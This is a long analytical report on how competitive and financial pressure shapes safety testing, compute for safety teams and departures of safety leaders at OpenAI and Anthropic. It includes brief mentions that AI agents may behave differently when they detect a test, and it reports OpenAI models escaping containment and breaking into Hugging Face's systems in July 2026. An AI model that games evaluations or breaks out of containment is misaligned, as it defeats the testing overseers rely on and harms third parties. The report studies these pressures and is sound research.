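The provider, whose position is closest to a frontier developer's, may invest too little. Its safety work helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Its safety level is a quarter of what would be best for the industry if ρ is 0.5, the provider captures half the benefit through subscription fees, and the agencies also do some safety training themselves. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several rival providers, in which competition lowers their fees but doesn't change their safety investment.

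### Why the models disagree

In both recent models, companies take business from one another, but the faster company gains it in Gan's model and the safer one gains it in Tsoy's. Which model fits depends on the kind of harm. A travel agency notices when a chatbot gives its customers bad advice and will pay to avoid it, but it gains nothing commercially from a chatbot that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Gan studies catastrophic risk but leaves out revenue from customers, while Tsoy does the reverse.

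The models also differ in who is harmed when a developer is reckless. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, developers that ignore safety procedures save money and move faster, but they risk a setback that affects only them and becomes more likely the more often they cut corners. Even a selfish developer therefore has a reason to be careful. The companies in Gan's model bear a third of the hazard they create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe everyone shares has no effect on the decision to race. If a disaster would be equally likely and equally harmful whether a company or its rival launched first, the company faces the same expected loss either way, and its only remaining consideration is the fear of coming second.

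That cancellation fails if a company thinks it would be more careful than its rival. Armstrong and colleagues also give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this implies a disaster hurts all teams equally. But teams in the Armstrong model can still lower the risk by winning carefully, so they usually take some precautions.

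Neither Gan nor Tsoy models a testing period before launch, so evidence about that period has to come from the developers and the people who work for them.

### Testing time at OpenAI

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. The company said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

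The Financial Times published a broader account on 11 April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said testing time had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week with newer models. The word "reckless" in its title came from a current tester.

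If GPT-4o's tests took a week in 2024, much of the fall in testing time from months to days had already happened a year before the Financial Times described it, and events in early 2025 could not have caused that part. The comparison is rough, since the Post wrote about one set of tests and the six months for GPT-4 may have included many kinds.

The number of days is also an imperfect measure of how much testing took place. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model. Testing can therefore start before the model is finished, so fewer days at the end don't necessarily mean less testing overall. But those tests don't cover later changes to the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical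 to the final models.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to automated tests, which can do in hours what used to take people weeks. In these replies, OpenAI defended the quality of its testing but did not dispute that the timetable was shorter.

OpenAI appears to have skipped some tests altogether, which automation would not explain. It had committed to checking its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by retraining versions of them on specialised data to see what a determined user could get out of them. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, and its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish.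 If it did not, the missing tests are better evidence of weaker testing than the number of days spent on it, because a faster process would not make this check unnecessary.

The Investing.com summary also mentions fewer resources, so testers may have lost staff or compute as well as time. However, people involved blamed competition, telling the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Testers can reliably report how long they had, but they may know less about why managers chose a release date.

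Extending the comparison to 2026 would require knowing when each developer finished and launched each model. Launch dates are public. Deciding when a model was finished takes some judgement if the company keeps training and testing successive checkpoints, so a useful record would list when each major test began and ended and which version it covered.

### The rival-adjustment clause

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It included a provision for cases where another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that in such cases "we may adjust our requirements".

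OpenAI attached four conditions. It would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* said the third condition required that overall risk not increase. OpenAI's version is looser because of the word "meaningfully", since several small increases could each pass.

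There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If a rival already offers a dangerous capability to anyone who asks, OpenAI's refusal to offer it protects few people and sends its customers to a less careful company. But if developers follow this reasoning, the least careful one can influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI would also be judging a change it stood to benefit from. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject safety recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

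The clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also complicates OpenAI's answer to the story about testing times. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about that story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated framework, which also set out when OpenAI could lower its requirements because of a competitor.

OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it makes under the clause. If it keeps that promise, outsiders will learn of adjustments from the company itself, which makes the clause easier to monitor than a shortened test. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but that description does not show whether the framework's clauses had changed.

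OpenAI had earlier proposed the opposite response to a close race. Its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), warns of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and help it instead. The 2025 clause deals with a less careful rival, so it does not formally conflict with the Charter.

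Developers could also agree among themselves to keep testing periods long, so that none would be at a disadvantage for waiting alone. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law discourages such agreements, because competitors who jointly delay their products may appear to be restricting output. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless cooperated in 2025 by evaluating each other's models in a pilot exercise. A legal duty to test, such as the one the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most powerful models, avoids the antitrust problem because it does not require an agreement between companies.

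### Explaining when and where cuts happen

Rivalry affects every frontier developer at once, so explaining why one of them shortens its tests in a particular year requires a factor that varies, such as how close its nearest rival is.

OpenAI's record is at least consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' prediction about a shrinking lead. GPT-4 had few close competitors in early 2023, and OpenAI had tested it for six months. By April 2025, the company reportedly felt it had to hurry to keep up with three others. But by then it also had more revenue at stake, different safety leaders and better automated tests, so comparing these two points in time cannot separate the effect of a smaller lead from the effects of everything else.

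The prediction also depends on what developers know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know only their own capability, the weakest teams cut safety the most. Cuts at a lagging developer would therefore fit this version of the model, while cuts at a leader would fit the version in which teams also know their rivals' capability. An outsider testing either version would first need to find out what a developer knew about its rivals when it set the launch date.

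When a developer shortens testing soon after a rival's launch, the timing is weak evidence that the launch was the cause, because launches are so common. If each of a developer's four main rivals releases a major model every three months on average, at random times, the chance that at least one does so in any given 30 days is about 74%. Most shortened tests would therefore come within 30 days of a rival's launch even if the launch had nothing to do with them. It would be better to compare one developer's releases over several years and check whether testing was shorter when a rival had launched unexpectedly early than when it had launched on schedule.

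Developers sometimes slow down despite competition. Anthropic says it delayed Mythos, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen safeguards. These decisions are a reason to be cautious when executives blame competitors for a weaker commitment, as Jared Kaplan did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He may well have been right about the pressure, but his explanation also implies that any company in Anthropic's position would have done the same.

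Competition explains shorter testing periods more directly than it explains the breakup of a safety team. A launch date limits testers' time whatever anyone thinks of their work, but a manager can keep a safety team intact through any number of launches. Competition and a team's breakup can still be connected, as Mark Chen's July 2026 memo on faster release cycles at OpenAI suggests, but the breakup also depends on how managers decide to organise the company, and a rival's launch does not determine that decision.

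## Revenue, fundraising and the internal contest for compute

Managers also decide which teams get chips. At OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, they reviewed the allocation every quarter, and safety researchers competed for chips with the teams training new models and the teams running ChatGPT.

Teams compete intensely for computing capacity because a developer cannot add chips quickly. Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, in deals it made or amended between May and October 2026. It did not expect all of that capacity until December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If demand for a product jumps in the meantime, the extra chips have to come from another team.

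### How a shortage raises the price of safety research

Running safety research on idle chips costs a developer little more than the electricity, but when customers want more computing power than the company can supply, it gives up the revenue it could have earned by serving them with those chips.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in almost $7. At the same ratio, the roughly $360 million of compute that Anthropic may have spent on safety would have brought in about $2.5 billion in revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that customers were waiting for those chips and would have paid as much as existing customers did.

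A developer can also put a dollar value on chips for training, though a less exact one. If 5% more chips would finish a 100-day training run about five days sooner, a manager can estimate the revenue from five more days of sales. A safety researcher who asks for the same chips might offer a better understanding of whether future models will deceive their testers. If the research succeeds, it prevents an accident, and nobody can show afterwards that the accident would have happened.

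The order in which a company allocates compute to its teams matters as much as the size of the shortage. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for customers, 54 for capability research and 6 for safety. A popular new feature then doubles customer demand to 80 units.

| Situation | Total | Customers | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 40 | 54 | 6 |
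| Demand doubles, equal cuts for everyone | 100 | 57.1 | 38.6 | 4.3 |
| Demand doubles, customers first | 100 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Total compute then doubles, customers first | 200 | 80 | 108 | 12 |

With equal percentage cuts, the safety researchers lose 29% of their compute. If the company serves customers first and divides the rest as before, they lose two-thirds of it, even though the business is doing well that quarter. If the company doubles its chips and customer demand stays at 80, they end up with twice their original compute. The researchers are short of compute between a surge in demand and the arrival of the chips that the added revenue pays for. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, that shortage may never end.

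### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

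The team never received the promised compute, according to Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

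Under these readings, OpenAI owed very different amounts of compute by the time the team closed, a little over ten months after the pledge. Let Q be one year's use of all the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed over four years | Owed by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 0.80Q | 0.17Q |
| 5% each year | 0.20Q | 0.04Q |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 0.20Q | 0.01Q |

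All of Kahn's sources said that the team got nothing close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. That is enough to show that OpenAI fell behind on the first reading. Whether it fell behind on the other two depends on whether the team got, say, 4% or 1%, and none of the sources gave a figure. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

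The Superalignment team's rejected requests for extra compute are better evidence of a problem than the missing percentage. The team's allocation came from OpenAI's quarterly compute budget. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra time on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's requests for comment.

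In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

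OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying that the company needed to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose. They also described an approach that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories for making later ones safe. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the refused requests.

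Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly described the dispute from the team's side. They also had a lot to lose by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, although Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Several sources still gave matching accounts, and Leike made the central complaint under his own name, so the refusals probably happened, but the managers' reasons for them are much less certain.

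### Refusals before resignations

Five sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's support and then rehired him after a staff revolt. But a sixth said the team had lacked compute from the beginning.

According to both accounts, the refusals came months before the resignations of May 2024, so the resignations cannot have caused them. Leike gave the shortage as one of his complaints, so it seems to have contributed to his departure.

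Sutskever's case is more complicated because he stopped working at OpenAI in November 2023, six months before he formally left, so his absence could have affected the team's compute well before his official departure. The sources told Kahn that he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If the shortage began only after November, his absence could have started it. If the sixth source was right, the team was already short of chips while he was still there, and his absence made the shortage worse.

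OpenAI may have had different reasons for closing the team and for refusing it chips. It dissolved the team within days of losing both of the team's leaders, and having to replace two leaders at once gives managers an occasion to reorganise. The earlier refusals also made the team easier to close.

Money is a plausible explanation for the refusals, but not the only one. OpenAI may have wanted the chips to serve ChatGPT's customers or to train a model that would keep it ahead of rivals. Its leaders may also have doubted that the team's research would work, as their stated preference for testing current models suggests. A log of every team's flex requests would help separate these explanations. Similar refusal rates across most teams would suggest that OpenAI was short of chips, whereas approving most requests from product teams and refusing most from Superalignment would suggest that managers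 gave product work priority.

### Three kinds of financial pressure

A developer can run short of cash, fall behind the growth its investors expect, or face new demands as it prepares to go public. People often call all three "commercial pressure", but they can affect different safety resources.

OpenAI had the most obvious cash problem at the end of 2026. It was on course to burn $45 billion that year, about 80% more than it had forecast in February, and expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). It was trying to raise $20 billion and had found $11 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had cut its target from $30 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected. At $45 billion a year, $20 billion would last a little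 over five months.

An AI developer can run short of cash while it has spare chips. Anthropic warned investors that slow growth could leave it short of money because its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer in that position would still have the chips it had contracted for, but fewer customers using them. Its safety researchers might get more compute just as it stopped hiring safety staff or paying outside testers. It might also rent out the spare chips or use them for training. Strong sales bring in money for salaries but leave fewer chips to spare.

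Growth expectations can put pressure on a company even when it has plenty of cash. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic still had most of the $141 billion it had raised. It did not need to cut a few hundred million dollars of safety compute to pay its bills, but investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion are paying for growth that has not happened yet.

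OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 36 times the roughly $35 billion in revenue it expected that year. NTV reported that the company had told investors its revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027. If investors kept to the same multiple, a delay that reduced annual revenue by $1 billion would lower the valuation by about $36 billion. Investors who understood that the delay was temporary would lower it by less. Even so, an executive may care more about how a late launch affects the valuation than about the lost sales.

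The strongest evidence about preparation for a listing is a memo that Brockman sent to OpenAI's staff on 3 December 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's guiding measure. Brockman said staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and plan around six months instead of two years. He gave the listing as a reason, writing that a public company would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics".

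At an assumed discount rate of 50% a year, a dollar of revenue is worth 82 cents today if it arrives in six months, 44 cents if it arrives in two years and 20 cents if it arrives in four years, the length of the Superalignment pledge. A safety project that never brings in revenue is worth nothing by this measure at any discount rate, so it can survive only if the company makes an exception for it.

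Brockman made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for reasoning models, in which OpenAI would keep investing, Constantin reported. He also told staff to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission" and promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. None of this is a safety cut, but making safety part of every project does not entitle a separate safety team to any chips. Brockman also wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI use more compute for "revenue-generating purposes".

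The memo also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a listing. On the day Brockman sent it, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's internal target. OpenAI was also still short of its fundraising goal. Any of these problems could have led a company to tell its staff to focus on revenue.

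### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and expects to list in the first half of 2027, but has not set a date. Of the two, only Anthropic is public, and it has not been public long enough to provide much evidence of what happens to safety resources after a listing.

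Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model, because its founders control most of the votes. But they can sell their shares, and a fall in the price would hurt the company's staff. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which carried NPR reporting. If news of a delayed model pushed the price down by 5%, employees would lose an average of about $2.2 million each on paper.

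Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders may have to wait as long as 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. Staff owned valuable shares before the listing, but the price changed only at funding rounds and private sales. Now the market can respond to a safety decision within minutes. Legal experts told NPR that concern about the share price might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

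A listing can also relieve pressure. Before the sale, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that public investors would make Anthropic less dependent on large technology companies such as Google and Amazon. A developer with many small investors need not worry that one of them will demand a faster release in return for the next round of funding.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the opening of trading that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. This sounds firmer than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The first costly delay after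 the listing will be a better guide to how Anthropic will act than either statement.

Pressure from safety supporters may be weakening. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it. If those supporters leave or stop being heard, investors' demands will meet less resistance inside the company.

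### Airlines, factories and newly listed companies

Economists have studied how financial pressure affects safety in industries where accidents are easier to count. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the finances and safety records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the connection was strongest among the smaller carriers.

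One explanation for Rose's correlation between low profits and accidents is that an airline can save money now by spending less on maintenance or training, while the extra accidents come later. But bad management could also cause both losses and accidents, so the correlation does not prove that low profits made flying more dangerous. Profit is also a poor measure of financial strain at a frontier developer. Anthropic has reported a net loss every year since its founding, yet investors have given it more money than it has spent. Rose's result applies best to a company that is losing money and struggling to raise more, as OpenAI was in late 2026.

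Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw came closer to identifying a cause in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), which combined injury records from US workplaces with companies' financial data. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, and they rose after a negative shock to cash flow and fell after a positive one. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, which suggests that some of the savings on safety were a false economy.

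If the same pattern holds for AI developers, a successful funding round should help safety most at a company that was short of cash, so it would do more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. But the pressure to cut safety spending could be stronger at an AI developer than in a factory. An employer pays for injuries through lost work, insurance premiums and compensation claims, while the worst harm from an AI model could fall on people who have never dealt with its developer. The developer would then save money by cutting safety without bearing most of the harm.

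Neither study deals with listing, and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because companies often go public at a high point. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) instead compares US companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from the quality of the companies, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing, since a market fall leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

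Going public reduced the quality of companies' own innovation by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. The number of patents did not fall noticeably. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed produced less influential work, and the companies bought more technology from outside.

Bernstein studied patents rather than safety research, and the companies in his study were far smaller than Anthropic. The founders' voting control may also protect Anthropic's researchers from shareholders. But two of his findings are relevant. Staff at a newly listed company can sell their shares, so the ones with the most options can afford to leave. And a company can produce as many patents as before while its research becomes less ambitious. A safety team could likewise drop its most difficult projects and keep publishing papers at the same rate, so paper counts would not show the change.

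### Revenue that pays for safety

Customers compete with safety researchers for chips now, but their payments help buy the chips that arrive next year. Brockman made this argument in his memo, writing that revenue helps pay for OpenAI's research and compute. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Research had far more chips as a result, even though this spending fell as a share of revenue, from roughly 100% to 36%.

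Whether safety benefits from this depends on how fast customers use up the new supply. In the earlier example of a company that serves customers first, research gets more compute only if supply grows by more than customer demand. If total compute doubled to 200 units but customer demand rose from 40 to 160, research would fall from 60 units to 40 and safety from 6 to 4, despite a fourfold increase in sales.

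Revenue can also give a company a direct reason to invest in safety if customers care about it. A bank that lets an AI agent move money, for example, has more to lose from a mistake than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30% in earlier periods. Brockman said that winning these customers required building confidence in the technology.

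OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made a similar point, saying that the company would delay a model that was too capable to release safely and that it had to be able to promise this to customers, regulators and governments, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*. Notably, a finance chief was treating the power to delay a release as good for the business in the same week that Brockman told staff to put revenue first.

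Anthropic made the argument in its S-1 mostly by warning that poor management of safety risks could damage its brand, business and financial results, NDTV Profit reported. Such warnings are weak evidence that customers will pay more for a safer model. Companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also have a legal reason to mention any danger that might later lead shareholders to sue.

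Another of Anthropic's warnings weakens the argument. A serious incident involving any frontier developer's AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, a developer that spends heavily on preventing accidents could still lose sales because of another developer's accident. Each developer's safety work would also partly protect its rivals, and none of them could charge customers for that protection.

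Customers also have trouble judging what they are buying. They can see whether an AI agent follows instructions, but not whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. They therefore give developers little reason to fund long-term research like Superalignment's. Credible outside audits might change that by giving customers something to compare.

OpenAI's results in the third quarter of 2026 are rough evidence that business customers don't punish developers for safety failures. In July, its AI models escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's annualised revenue still rose by 70% from the previous quarter, and Brockman credited a doubling of its business with companies.

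OpenAI's growth stopped in October and November. The Wall Street Journal attributed much of the slowdown to a disappointing reception for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2, according to NTV. On that account, OpenAI lost more business because of the model than because it lost control of its agents. The loss of control may still have contributed, since large customers may need several months to change suppliers.

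## Departures of safety leaders and the reorganisations around them

A safety team's share of a company's chips also depends on who argues for it. Ilya Sutskever reportedly did so for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave the company in two years by aidatumpoint's count in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. OpenAI closed or merged several of these leaders' teams around the time they left. The departures may have led to the closures, but a leader may also resign because the company has already decided to cut the team.

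### How losing a leader could shrink a team

OpenAI's managers divided up compute every quarter, so a safety team without a leader for nine months would go through three reviews. If it lost a tenth of its compute at each review because nobody senior objected, it would end up with about 73% of what it had, even though no manager planned a cut of that size. An interim head may not prevent this, since someone hoping for the permanent job has reason to avoid a fight with the executives who will award it.

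Staff may also follow a leader out. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. The group lost about 14 people in eight months, compared with the three or so it would have lost with ordinary turnover of, say, 15% a year.

OpenAI was growing quickly at the same time, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. The 30 AGI safety staff in Kokotajlo's estimate would have been 3.9% of the earlier workforce, and the 16 who remained would have been 0.9% of the later one. If nobody had left, the share would still have fallen to 1.8%, so growth and departures each roughly halved it. These figures are approximate and depend on one former employee's judgement of who counted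 as AGI safety staff.

Kokotajlo described these people as "individually giving up" rather than leaving as a group. That sounds more like many people reacting to the same conditions than like loyalty to a departed leader.

A leader's departure also makes it easier to merge a safety team into another team. While the leader is in place, executives who want a merger have to demote or move that person. Once the leader has left, they can spend months recruiting a successor or assign the staff to an existing manager, which is quicker and cheaper.

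### When the departure is not the cause

Jan Leike resigned after OpenAI refused requests for compute from its Superalignment team, so the refusals seem to have at least partly caused his departure, rather than the other way round. A departure and a cut can also have a common cause. An executive who wants faster launches might shrink a safety team and so make its leader's job unattractive, in which case persuading the leader to stay would not save the team.

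These explanations imply different patterns. If losing an advocate causes cuts, a team's resources should fall after its leader leaves and recover when a strong successor arrives. If a cut causes the resignation, resources should fall before the leader leaves. If a change of strategy causes both, leaders outside safety should leave too, and safety teams that keep their leaders should also lose resources.

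OpenAI's leadership changes in the summer of 2026 partly fit the idea of a common cause, because they extended well beyond safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed them mainly to strategy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and one source called the exits an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. OpenAI replaced its head of revenue and its head of safety in the same summer, so it was probably not singling out safety. But the exits did not all have one cause. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second-in-command, had been on leave for health reasons, and no source told Axios why Heidecke in particular had left.

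### The November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounted. Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, voted for the dismissal and then reversed his position. More than 700 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and he was back within days.

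Many observers saw the crisis over Altman's firing as a fight between safety and commercial speed. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought that reporting by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported this view. OpenAI gave a different explanation after an inquiry that directors who had fired Altman demanded as a condition of leaving. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the inquiry but produced no written report. The journalist Ronan Farrow, interviewed in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, said that only an 800-word press release emerged, in which OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust.

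Farrow's investigation for The New Yorker, published in April 2026, drew on secret memos that Sutskever had compiled. According to Tech Brew, it argues that OpenAI systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. Sutskever was a party to the dispute, so his memos are good evidence of what he believed at the time but weaker evidence of what Altman intended.

Whatever the board's motive, safety advocates lost standing. Sutskever never returned to the office. Helen Toner, another director who had voted against Altman, left the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had earlier quarrelled with her over an AI safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised OpenAI. About nine in ten employees had signed the letter supporting Altman, so anyone who still doubted him was in a small minority.

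Some of the employees who signed cared about safety. Miles Brundage, one of OpenAI's most prominent safety and policy researchers, was among the first to sign. At least one signatory told The Obsolete Newsletter that they had since changed their mind.

The clearest loss in the November 2023 crisis was of authority, because directors willing to overrule the chief executive had tried and failed. Most of the people who described Superalignment's compute shortage also said that it worsened after the crisis, and the number of AGI safety staff fell over the following months. The crisis could therefore be a common cause of Sutskever's exit and his team's difficulties, though probably not the only one. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that safety culture had suffered "over the past years",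 a period that began well before the crisis.

OpenAI restored some formal oversight. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the company had announced a new safety committee less than ten days after dissolving Superalignment. A committee can question a launch but does not run the experiments a research team would have run.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after six years. He had most recently advised its executives and board on how to prepare for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called this role essentially his dream job. He also announced that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team.

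In a message to staff that The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, Brundage wrote that the economists had recently moved out of his team and would report to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The remaining members would join other teams. Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that Joshua Achiam was building.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He thought some limits on what company researchers publish were reasonable, but OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. He also said he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company, and he wrote that he was excited to see it invest more in safety.

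The Obsolete Newsletter suggested that Brundage was more frustrated than he let on, and that he may have softened his criticism to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI. It also relayed one reader's inference that an adviser with nothing left to say had probably noticed that nobody was listening. This is speculation, but a polite farewell is weak evidence that a team had the resources it needed.

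OpenAI closed the team before its work was finished. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect the company's leaders to disagree.

The break-up left AGI Readiness without its own staff, although Brundage's message mentioned no layoffs. A colleague who had worked closely with him soon resigned too, telling staff that his departure and the end of the team had both influenced the decision. Brundage's departure also removed some authority, because he was a senior adviser whose job was to tell the board and executives what they were not ready for. Little compute was at stake, because a policy team doesn't need much. Brundage announced his resignation and the break-up together, so it is unclear from the dates which was decided first.

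The order of events is clearer for OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, whose leader left after the company disbanded it. On 25 September 2024, Altman announced that Achiam would lead the team. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said the same day that she was leaving. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became chief futurist. He resigned about five months later, in early July, according to a timeline in Gizmodo.

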